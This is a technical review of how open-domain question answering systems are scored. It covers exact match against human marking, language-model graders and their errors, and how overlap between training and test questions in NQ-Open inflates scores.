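Several groups of researchers had people re-mark systems' answers to find out how many correct ones exact match rejects. Exact match can still compare systems fairly if they all lose about the same number of points, so it matters which systems gain the most from human marking.

### Human marking in the EfficientQA competition

EfficientQA was a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020 for open-domain systems of limited size. One track had no limit, while others capped the program, model and stored text at 6 GiB or 500 MiB in total. The organisers built a new, hidden test set in the same way as NQ-Open. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) report that three people marked each answer from eight of the systems. The raters could search the web, and labelled each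 answer definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. At least two of the three had to agree on the final label.

| System | How it answers | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB Hybrid | FiD | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| MS UnitedQA | FiD and an extractive reader | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
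| FB system (6 GiB) | FiD | 53.3% | 65.2% | 76.1% |
| Soseki (6 GiB) | copies a span | 50.2% | 62.0% | 73.8% |
| R2-D2 (6 GiB) | FiD and an extractive reader | 47.3% | 59.0% | 70.3% |
| NAVER RDR (500 MiB) | copies a span | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| UCLNLP-FB (500 MiB) | repeats a stored answer | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| UCLNLP-FB (29 MB) | repeats a stored answer | 26.8% | 32.5% | 41.2% |

The systems gained between 5.7 and 13.5 points when only definitely correct answers were counted. The order changed in two places. FB Hybrid overtook MS UnitedQA, which had led by 0.1 points, and NAVER RDR overtook the larger UCLNLP-FB system, which had led by 1.4. The second change is more interesting because the two systems work so differently. UCLNLP-FB stores 2.3 million generated questions with their answers and returns the answer to the stored question most similar to the one asked. When it picks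 the wrong question, its answer is probably less likely to be a rewording of the correct answer.

Min and colleagues examined 50 questions for which exact match had rejected a definitely correct answer. In 60% of them, an answer meant the same as the reference, such as "around 930 BCE" for "about 930 BCE". Another 20% had an ambiguous name or event in the question, and in 14% the answer was either more or less detailed than the reference, such as a year instead of a month and year.

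The raters often disagreed with each other. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 69.2% of the time on which of the three labels to give. For "who has the most superbowl rings", two of the three raters called Tom Brady definitely correct, although two coaches have more. Each rater gave a different label to the Pittsburgh Steelers, the team with the most. These disagreements had little effect on the ranking. On the 51.5% of questions that were unambiguous, only MS UnitedQA and the 6 GiB FB system, which had been 0.6 points apart, changed places.

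### Twelve systems marked again

All the EfficientQA systems had learned to give short answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) added a general-purpose language model to the comparison in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions drawn at random from the NQ-Open test set. Ten of the systems retrieve passages, and the other two are versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, answering closed-book. The zero-shot version received only the question, while the few-shot version also received 64 example questions and answers from the training set.

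Together the systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two annotators marked each one without being told which system it came from or whether it was a reference answer, and they could search the web for evidence. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mainly to questions that were ambiguous, asked for lists or depended on the date. A third annotator settled those cases. Kamalloo and colleagues then added every accepted answer to the reference list and scored the systems again.

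| System | Exact match | Human marking | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 22.3 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 19.9 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 18.6 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 |
| FiD with RocketQAv2 | 49.8% | 70.1% | 20.3 |
| FiD with GAR+ | 50.8% | 69.4% | 18.6 |
| EviGen | 51.8% | 67.1% | 15.3 |
| FiD with Contriever | 46.5% | 66.5% | 20.0 |
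| FiD with ANCE+ | 48.2% | 65.8% | 17.6 |
| FiD with DPR | 47.8% | 64.8% | 17.0 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 12.9 |

DPR, which copies its answers from Wikipedia as the annotators did, gained the least from re-marking. Zero-shot InstructGPT gained the most because it usually answered in full sentences. The 64 examples showed it the expected style and raised its exact match score by 21.3 points, but its human score rose by only 4.4. Most of the exact match difference between the two versions therefore came from format.

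Human marking also changed the ranking. Few-shot InstructGPT moved from eleventh place to first, while EviGen, which learns to judge whether a passage supports an answer, fell from third to eighth. Few-shot InstructGPT's lead of 2.7 points amounts to eight answers out of 301 and could easily be due to chance. But it went from 12 points below DPR under exact match to 17 points above it under human marking, a change far too large to be due to chance.

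The annotators were the paper's authors, so they knew what the study was testing. Hiding the systems' names may not have helped much, because long sentences would often have come from InstructGPT. Some of their decisions are also open to dispute. They accepted "the 16th century" where the reference was "1524". They marked Jack Nicholson wrong for "who won the oscar for best actor in 1975?" because he received the award in 1976, though it was for a film released in 1975.

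### Why exact match missed 493 correct answers

The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with a list of possible answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
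| More or less detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag got its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "Mestizos" for Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the reference was "K'iche" |

Each cause needs a different remedy. In 10.1% of the 493 cases, the answer was an explanation that contained the reference, so a program could search the answer for it. Another 9.3% were different names for the same person or thing, which a database might list. In 11.4%, the answer added or dropped inessential words, as in "citizens" and "ordinary citizens", and a program would have to distinguish these from the words that matter. When the reference is wrong or the list of answers is incomplete, the marker has to know or look up the facts, because comparing meanings does not help.

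Regular expressions can handle some of the variation in wording, because each is a pattern that can match several forms of a name or date. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested seven of the systems on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, whose reference answers are regular expressions. Marking with these patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human marking, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but the scores were still 9.9 points too low on average. All seven systems scored below the best system from the 2002 TREC competition, which scored 88.1%, when marked with the patterns. The two InstructGPT versions beat it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points, only when people marked the answers.

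### EVOUNA and its different baseline

Wang and colleagues collected human verdicts on many more questions in a data set called EVOUNA. It covers five systems and the 3,020 NQ-Open questions left after they removed faulty and date-dependent ones.

| System | String matching | Human marking |
|---|---|---|
| FiD with DPR | 59.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 version | 57.9% | 73.0% |
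| ChatGPT, GPT-4 version | 61.8% | 78.8% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% |

FiD's exact match score is 59.2% in the study by Wang and colleagues but 47.8% in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. Part of the difference is that Wang and colleagues used the larger T5-large reader, and the removal of 590 faulty questions can explain the rest. In Izacard and Grave's original paper, the T5-large reader scored 51.4% on all 3,610 questions, or about 1,856 correct answers. A score of 59.2% on the remaining 3,020 questions is about 1,788 correct answers. If the reader Wang and colleagues used is as good as the original, it would have answered only 68 of the removed questions correctly, or 12%.

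For the four language models, "string matching" means the looser rule, under which an answer only has to contain a reference answer. The table's GPT-3.5 and the InstructGPT that scored 12.6% on exact match are the same model, text-davinci-003. It scores 50.7% under the looser rule, although on a different set of questions.

FiD gained 9.7 points from human marking in EVOUNA, compared with 17.0 in the earlier study. Stricter marking probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues also did their own marking, but they judged each answer against the references and kept references that had factual errors. For "was star wars a book or a movie first?", they kept "film" though they noted it was wrong, so a system that correctly answered "book" would lose the point. They also rejected misspelled answers and answers with fewer names than the question asked for. When a second person marked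 500 answers from each system, the two markers agreed on at least 95.5% of them.

### Adding other names to the reference list

The simplest way to improve a short list of reference answers is to add to it. Si and colleagues added alternative names from Freebase, where they found entries for 71.6% of the reference answers in Natural Questions. The entry for Sun Life Stadium, for example, supplies "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Dolphins Stadium". Their BERT reader gained only 1.5 points from the extra names, compared with the 12.9 points that DPR's similar reader gained from human marking. The gain was much smaller because different names for the same thing account for under a tenth of the 493 answers in the breakdown.

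A database can also supply wrong alternative answers. Freebase listed "France" as another name for "Paris", so "France" would be marked correct for a SQuAD question about which French city a torch relay started in. Such mistakes were rare on Natural Questions.

The extra names also helped in training by letting more passages count as containing the answer. The retrained reader scored 35.8% against the original references, up from 34.9%, so the names improved the reader as well as making the scoring more lenient.

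### A classifier trained on human verdicts

A model grader can judge answers whose wording isn't in the list of reference answers. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) built one called BEM (BERT matching) in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. Under their definition, an answer can replace the reference only if it contains all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous.

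Under this definition, one answer may be able to replace another but not the other way round. For a question about acquired conditions that cause immunodeficiency, "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" can replace the reference "HIV/AIDS" because it adds a relevant fact. If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" could not replace it, because that fact would be lost. Exact match and token F1 give the same score whichever answer is the reference.

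Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring. But "rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain" in a description of Southern California's weather, even though its token F1 is 0.67. "P is not equal to NP" shares five of its six words with "NP is not equal to co-NP", but it is a different claim about how hard computing problems are.

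Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD answers that did not match the reference. The raters saw the question, a Wikipedia passage, the reference and the system's answer. They judged 55% of the answer pairs equivalent, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. BEM is a BERT-base model trained on these ratings to predict whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. Its training answers came from reading-comprehension systems that copy spans, so few resembled the long answers that chat models write.

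### Language models as graders

A large language model can mark answers without special training. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT and GPT-4 the question, the reference answers and a system's answer, and asked each model whether the system's answer was correct. Such a grader can use facts it learned in pretraining, such as that Jicheng and Peking are former names of Beijing.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT grader | GPT-4 grader | Human marking |
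|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| FiD with DPR | 47.8% | 58.1% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Rank agreement with people (all 12 systems) | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | – |

The last row gives Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

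τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Twelve systems form 66 pairs. Exact match ranks 39 of them in the same order as people do and 24 in the opposite order, and the other three are ties. τ is therefore (39 − 24)/66, or 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

The two versions of InstructGPT cause most of the disagreement. For the ten retrieval systems alone, the published scores give a τ of 0.66 for exact match, 0.94 for BEM and 0.92 for the InstructGPT grader (with a small correction for ties). Exact match therefore ranks systems that answer in a similar style fairly well, and BEM ranks them almost exactly as people do.

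The graders also accepted many of the 493 correct answers that exact match had marked wrong. BEM rejected 217 of them, the InstructGPT grader 149 and GPT-4 137. The graders did worst where comparing an answer with the reference is not enough, as with incomplete lists and wrong references.

Long false answers were a more serious problem. The annotators had rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of these contained made-up or unsupported details, typically in long statements. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Accepting those 30 raised the model's score on the 301 questions by about 10 points, which helps explain why the InstructGPT grader ranked the zero-shot version first, ahead of the few-shot version that people preferred.

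The length and detail of the answers are a more likely cause of the zero-shot version's higher scores than bias in the InstructGPT grader towards its own output. The grader was marking its own answers in both cases, yet it scored the few-shot ones 8 points too low, and BEM, a different model, also scored the zero-shot version higher.

GPT-4 also made mistakes that exact match cannot make. It rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as an answer to who sings "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson, even though that was one of the reference answers.

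### Too strict as well as too lenient

The prompted grader in EVOUNA, GPT-3.5, had the opposite problem with long answers. It rejected too many correct ones.

| System | Score from people | Score from the GPT-3.5 grader | Grader agrees with people | String matching agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD with DPR | 68.9% | 67.3% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 58.8% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
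| ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 version | 73.0% | 63.0% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 version | 78.8% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 54.1% | 69.5% | 82.3% |

The grader ranked FiD first and Bing Chat last, while people ranked Bing Chat first and FiD fourth. String matching came much closer to the human ranking, swapping only FiD and the older ChatGPT. The grader accepted only 64.8% of the Bing Chat answers that people considered correct, compared with 94.2% for FiD. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra information and unusual format of Bing Chat's answers led the grader to misjudge them.

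When Wang and colleagues prompted the model grader to reason step by step, its agreement with people rose from 69.5% to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers but fell from 93.6% to 90.2% on FiD's. Asking it to give reasons for its verdict lowered agreement for every system.

Newer open models have done better. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested graders on four reading-comprehension data sets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Natural Questions was not among them. Eight language models answered the questions, and people marked all eight answers to 161 of the questions, or 1,288 answers. The table gives the average correlation with those human marks, where 1 is a perfect match.

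| Method | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as grader | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as grader | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as grader | 0.85 |

The figure for exact match may be unfairly low. One of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches in the human-marked sample, although it scored 61.0% on one of the four data sets and 34.2% on another. A representative sample would almost certainly have included some, so this one probably contains too many answers that exact match rejects. Also, only one person marked each answer.

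Grading quality varied with the type of answer. The correlation between Qwen's grades and people's was 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names, but 0.35 for occupations. Qwen accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", while people wanted the full list. Ho and colleagues found almost no tendency for models to favour their own answers, though Llama 3.1 8B did so slightly. They suggest that a clear reference answer gives models little opportunity to do this. Rewording the prompt also had little effect. The best results came from a prompt without the source text, which raised Qwen's correlation to 0.91.

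### Agreement beyond chance

A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate marks. If a grader gave every answer 0.3 points less than people did, the correlation could still be perfect. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, therefore also measured how often graders gave the same marks as people, with a correction for chance called Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

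Suppose people accept 70% of a system's answers. A grader that accepts every answer agrees with them 70% of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. For a grader that also accepts 70% of the answers and agrees with people 85% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.64.

Han and colleagues compared the marks that 54 models and three human annotators gave to 1,994 answers, using reference answers and allowing half marks. The annotators had an average κ of 0.80 with one another. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. GPT-4o met the first standard, with a correlation of 0.82, but not the second, with a κ of 0.73. Four models agreed with the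 annotators unusually well, which may mean that they are more reliable than a single person or that they miss the subtleties people disagree about.

The GPT-3.5 grader's weakness is clearer when the same formula is applied to the EVOUNA figures. Its κ with people is 0.85 for FiD's answers but only 0.36 for Bing Chat's. String matching has a κ of 0.78 for FiD and 0.57 for Bing Chat, so it agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did on Bing Chat's long answers.

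This correction is still necessary with newer models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders, including several released in early 2026. Their graders chose the better of two responses instead of marking short answers, so the figures do not carry over directly to NQ-Open. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, raw agreement was about 85%, but κ was only about 0.48. Chance alone doesn't explain such a large drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a κ of 0.70. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues excluded from raw agreement.

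A grader can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts when tested again, but both were strongly biased by a response's position in the prompt. Getting the same score from a grader twice is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

### Why a correction from one system may fail on another

If a grader's error rates were the same for every system, researchers could measure them once and correct all later scores:

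corrected score = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

A grader's true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. For FiD's answers in EVOUNA, the GPT-3.5 grader's rates are 94.2% and about 7.6%. The same grader accepted 54.1% of Bing Chat's answers. Correcting that score with the FiD rates gives (54.1 − 7.6) / (94.2 − 7.6), or about 54%, which is almost unchanged and still far below the 79.9% that people gave Bing Chat.

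Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem with AI agents that fix software bugs, where running the program's tests shows whether a fix works. The graders accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, perhaps because those failures looked more convincing. Correcting a new version's score with the grader's error rates on the previous version raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Question answering may behave differently, but the long false answers that fooled the InstructGPT grader suggest a similar risk. Li recommends having people check a sample of current answers from both systems being compared.

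### When exact match is enough

Exact match is most reliable when it accepts an answer. In EVOUNA, people agreed that 99.6% of the FiD answers it accepted were correct, as were at least 96% of the language model answers accepted by the looser string rule. Exact match is also adequate for comparing systems that give short answers in a similar style, if their scores are far enough apart. When Kamalloo and colleagues tested ten retrieval systems, exact match and human marking ranked seven of the 45 pairs differently, and the exact match scores in those pairs were no more than 2 points apart. The two reversals in EfficientQA also involved gaps of less than 2 points.

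For smaller gaps, or for models that answer in sentences, Ho and colleagues recommend using a model grader only on answers that fail exact match. In their tests, this gave nearly the same scores as using the grader on every answer. It also costs less and prevents mistakes like GPT-4's rejection of "Jermaine Jackson". The grader can still accept false answers, because those fail exact match and are sent to it.

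## How much of the score comes from questions seen in training

A correct answer gets the same credit even if the system repeated it from training, no matter who marks it. Natural Questions gave an early sign that this might matter. Kwiatkowski and colleagues split their questions at random, and of the Wikipedia pages paired with development questions, 79% are also paired with at least one training question. They tried a baseline that finds the training question with the most similar wording and copies its annotation, which can only work if both questions are paired with the same page. It reached an F1 of 32.4% on long answers, compared with 27.8% for always choosing the first paragraph and 46.1% for Document-QA, a trained reading-comprehension system.

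Training and test questions can reasonably share pages, since one page about a television series can answer dozens of different questions. Shared questions are a bigger problem. The data set excludes identically worded questions but not paraphrases.

### A third of the test questions are repeats

In a 2020 study of overlap between training and test sets, Lewis and colleagues counted the test questions that paraphrase a training question. They first compared answers, which a program can do. For 63.6% of NQ-Open test questions, at least one reference answer also appears as an answer in the training set.

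Human annotators identified repeated questions, because a program would miss some paraphrases and accept some false ones. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, an annotator looked through up to 50 training questions whose answers were the same or partly the same, and marked any that asked the same thing. Annotators found at least one repeat for 32.5% of the test questions, and those questions had an average of 2.8 repeats. Two annotators labelled 100 of the examples separately and agreed on 93% of them.

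| Test question | Answer | Training question |
|---|---|---|
| who plays max voice in a goofy movie | Jason Marsden | who does max voice in a goofy movie |
| where are the cones in the eye located | retina | where are cone cells located in the eye |
| who played pink in pink floyd the wall | Bob Geldof | who played pink in the movie the wall |
| who led the conquest of the incas in south america | Francisco Pizarro | conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru |

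In a sample of 100 repeated test questions paired with their training versions, 81 pairs differed by only one or two words. The true share of repeats in NQ-Open may be slightly above 32.5%, because annotators never saw paraphrases whose recorded answers looked completely different from the test question's. TriviaQA and WebQuestions have similar shares, at 33.6% and 27.5%.

### Splitting the score

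Lewis and colleagues then divided the test questions into three groups and scored existing systems on each. Questions in the first group have a paraphrase in the training set. In the second, the question is new but its answer appears in the training set with a different question. In the third, neither the question nor the answer appears there. The nearest-question program in the last row uses DPR's question vectors to measure similarity.

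| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, large | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| RAG | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| DPR | 41.3% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| T5, closed-book | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Nearest training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0% |

The nearest-question program must score zero in the last column because it can only return answers from the training set. BART scores barely higher there, although it can in principle generate any answer. On repeated questions, the program scores the same as DPR, which searches 21 million passages.

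To see how much each group adds to the total, multiply its score by its share of the test set. The shares are 32.5% for repeated questions, 63.6 − 32.5 = 31.1% for questions where only the answer has appeared, and 36.4% for the rest:

score = 0.325 × (repeated) + 0.311 × (only the answer seen) + 0.364 × (neither seen)

For FiD this gives 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6 = 50.8, close to its measured 51.4%. The sums differ slightly from the measured totals because the first share comes from a sample of 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of about three points.

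| Points contributed by each group | Repeated question | Only the answer seen | Neither seen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, large | 23.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 50.8 |
| DPR | 22.6 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 40.3 |
| FiD's lead over DPR | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| T5, closed-book | 25.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 35.4 |
| Nearest training question | 22.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 24.7 |

Repeated questions account for almost half of FiD's correct answers and about 70% of T5's. FiD's overall score of 51.4% therefore overstates how well it would do on questions not seen in training. On the two groups without repeats combined, FiD scores about 41%, DPR about 26% and T5 about 15%.

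Only 0.6 of the 10.4 points by which FiD leads DPR come from questions repeated from training. All the trained systems do about equally well on these questions, which add 22 to 25 points to each system's total. The rest of FiD's lead comes from new questions, where a better way of reading passages ought to help. The overlap inflates the scores of retrieval systems much more than it distorts their ranking. It also makes closed-book models look better relative to retrieval systems. T5 is 4.7 points behind DPR overall, but about 11 points behind on new questions.

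A system may answer a repeated question correctly without recalling the answer from training. Questions that several people ask tend to be about well-known things, which are easier to find and read about. DPR's retriever also does better on repeated questions. The third group may be hard for reasons unrelated to novelty. Its answers include strings such as "1,020 – 1,080 kg", which a system could easily get right in substance but fail to match exactly. The cleanest test would be to delete the repeats from the training set, retrain the same system and compare the results. Without that test, the 37-point gap between FiD's first and third groups is an upper estimate of how much repetition helps it, assuming that the repeated questions are easier even without the repetition.

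### New entities and new combinations

The third group mixes several kinds of novelty. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, tried to separate them. They broke each question into its question word, verb, named entities and remaining phrases, then compared these parts with the training questions. Four annotators checked the results, which left 2,539 test questions in three groups:

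- 837 repeated questions.
- 1,105 questions that combine familiar parts in a new way. "When is the next scandal episode coming out" is one, because training includes the same question about another series, *Fairy Tail*.
- 597 questions that name at least one entity absent from the training questions, such as the song "The Glory of Love".

| System | Repeated question | New combination | New entity |
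|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9% | 40.0% | 47.7% |
| RAG | 75.8% | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| DPR | 71.3% | 25.9% | 33.8% |
| T5, closed-book | 81.5% | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| BART, closed-book | 76.3% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

Closed-book models do worst on questions about new entities, as expected, because they have to answer from what they learned in training. Retrieval systems do worst on new combinations of parts seen in training. DPR's top-20 retrieval accuracy was 89.5% for repeated questions, but it was almost the same for new combinations (74.7%) and new entities (75.4%), so its retriever doesn't explain why new combinations are harder.

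Liu and colleagues directly tested whether unfamiliar names make the reader less accurate. They took 100 questions, each with one entity that was not in the training questions, and replaced that entity in both the question and the retrieved passages with one that was. FiD gave the same answer in 73% of cases, and faults in the replacement procedure caused some of the changes. Only three wrong answers became right. Evidently, a new name does little to reduce FiD's accuracy when a good passage about it is available.

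On new combinations, accuracy was lower for entities that appeared more often in training. Many of the most common entities are countries, which have many similar passages. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD gave the number of farms, 2.2 million, instead of the 3.2 million farmers reported in the same article. Other questions in this group are ambiguous. In the development data from AmbigQA, half of the questions that mention "US" have more than one answer. A system that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia also can't be expected to answer when the next episode of *Scandal* comes out. So the low scores on new combinations probably reflect the quality of the questions as well as a failure to generalise.

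FiD was also more accurate on question patterns that occur often in training, such as "who plays [someone] in [something]". Liu and colleagues estimate that its score would be about 11 points higher if it answered every pattern equally well.

They also suggest that closed-book models fall back on answers to similar training questions. T5's answers occur in the training data for 63.2% of questions with new combinations and 53.3% of those with new entities. But even a perfect model would often give answers that occur in the training data, because about 46% of the non-repeated test questions have a correct answer that occurs there, based on the shares that Lewis and colleagues measured.

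### Answering by looking up generated questions

If a third of the test questions can be answered by lookup, a larger collection of stored questions should answer more. Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, built one with 65 million questions. (The three researchers behind the overlap study are among the authors of both this paper and the one by Liu and colleagues.) Their method has four steps:

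1. A model ranks all 21 million Wikipedia passages by how likely people are to ask about them, and the top 10 million go forward.
2. Other models pick out likely answers in each passage.
3. BART writes questions for each answer.
4. FiD tries to answer each question from passages that it retrieves itself. The question stays only if FiD arrives at the answer it was written for.

The last step, filtering, discards more than three quarters of the 279 million questions, including many that make sense only with their source passage. It also makes lookup more accurate. In a test on development questions using part of the collection, lookup scored 21.6% without a filter, 28.3% when the filtering model was given the source passage, and 38.6% when the model had to retrieve passages itself.

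The lookup system, RePAQ, turns a new question into a vector, finds the stored question with the closest vector, and returns its answer. For "who was the film chariots of fire about", it finds "who was the main character in chariots of fire" and answers "Eric Liddell". RePAQ scores 41.2%, about the same as DPR, and answers 1,100 questions per second, while FiD-large answers about one every two seconds. With a second network that compares the 50 closest questions to the new one more carefully, RePAQ scores 47.7%, higher than RAG.

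| System | Repeated question | Only the answer seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, large | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| RePAQ | 73.5% | 39.7% | 26.0% |
| DPR | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| BART, trained on the 65 million questions and then NQ-Open | 69.8% | 22.2% | 7.5% |

RePAQ beats DPR even where neither the question nor the answer occurs in NQ-Open's training set, and it reads no passages at test time. However, RePAQ's own collection of questions often contains these questions or paraphrases of them. When RePAQ answered correctly, the question it found was a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time, and 9% of all test questions are in its collection word for word.

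This is a fair method, since the generating models learned from training questions what people tend to ask, and FiD read the passages before the test instead of during it. Lewis, Wu and colleagues describe the result as "pre-empting and caching" the questions that people may ask. But a score on "new" questions doesn't prove that a system read anything after receiving them. BART, trained on the same 65 million questions, gained much less from them than RePAQ, so storing the answers as text worked far better than storing them in BART's weights.

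Lookup errors are also easy to predict, because a poor match between questions usually means a wrong answer. If both systems can skip a quarter of the questions, RePAQ gets 59% of the rest right and FiD gets 55%. A combined system uses RePAQ for the 57% of questions where its confidence is highest and FiD for the rest. It scores 52.3%, slightly above FiD alone, and runs about twice as fast.

### The case for counting recall

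A test set full of repeats can reasonably be defended because real users repeat questions too. Google states that 15% of the searches it receives each day are new, so the other 85% have been made before. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), the share of new searches was 25% in 2007 and has been 15% since 2013. A random split of real queries rewards a system for storing the answers to common questions, and a search engine that did this would serve most of its users well.

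The new test questions of the EfficientQA competition support this view. DPR did worse on them, scoring 36.6%, which Min and colleagues attribute to the later date of the annotations. But the smallest winning system, a 29 MB lookup program, scored 26.8%. It stored only the Natural Questions training data, the competition's development questions and 40,000 generated questions. Repeated questions therefore occur in more than one test set.

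Google's figure is only loosely related to NQ-Open. It covers all searches, including one-word searches for a website, while Natural Questions includes only queries of eight words or more, which are less likely to recur exactly. It also compares each search with everything Google has ever received, whereas NQ-Open has 79,168 training questions. On the other hand, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used only queries that several people had typed within a short period, which makes repeats more likely.

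The bigger weakness of the defence is that remembered answers go out of date. The test set repeats training questions about who has scored the most goals in the Premier League and which American football team has played in the most Super Bowls. A system that recalls its training answer will be right only until the record changes. RePAQ's operators could at least correct a stored answer by editing one line.

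Recall is useful, but it is a different ability from finding and using evidence. Reporting scores for the three groups separately would satisfy both sides of this argument and take almost no extra work, because Lewis and colleagues released their labels.

### When the training set is the web

All of this assumes that "seen in training" means the 79,168 questions of the NQ-Open training set. A language model pretrained on web text has seen far more than that. In 2020, T5 correctly answered 9.4% of the questions whose answers never occur in that set. It may have learned a few of those answers from the development questions, which it also trained on, but it presumably learned most of them in pretraining. Later, zero-shot InstructGPT scored 71.4% under human marking without being given any passages.

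Pretraining data can contain a test question with its answer, a paraphrase of the question, or just the fact needed to answer it. The first case is likely for NQ-Open, whose test answers have been public since 2019. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, forums and derived data sets, where developers have trouble excluding them from training data.

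The most direct estimate for Natural Questions comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models. It classes 52% of the Natural Questions evaluation data as contaminated, meaning that similar text exists in the training corpus. It then compares the score on the whole set with the score on the clean part alone. The differences for the three sizes of model were 1.6, 0.9 and 0.8 points. Since about half of the questions are contaminated, the gap between contaminated and clean questions is roughly twice as large:

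gap = difference / share contaminated = 1.6 / 0.52 = 3.1 points

For the other two sizes it is 1.7 and 1.5 points. The report concludes that contamination had "virtually no effect" on Natural Questions. This is good evidence that the Llama models' scores did not come mainly from memorised test items, but we can infer little from it about whether the models needed to look anything up. A model trained on many pages that mention Bob Geldof playing Pink will answer correctly whether or not one of them contained the test question.

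Searching for matching text also misses paraphrases, the most common kind of repeat in NQ-Open. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical current procedure. The models' developers searched their training data for runs of eight tokens shared with a benchmark question and removed the matching documents, and they acknowledge that this does not find paraphrases. In the table of repeats, the two questions about Pink share a run of only four words, and the two about *A Goofy Movie* share a run of six. If a token is about a word, an eight-token search would miss both pairs.

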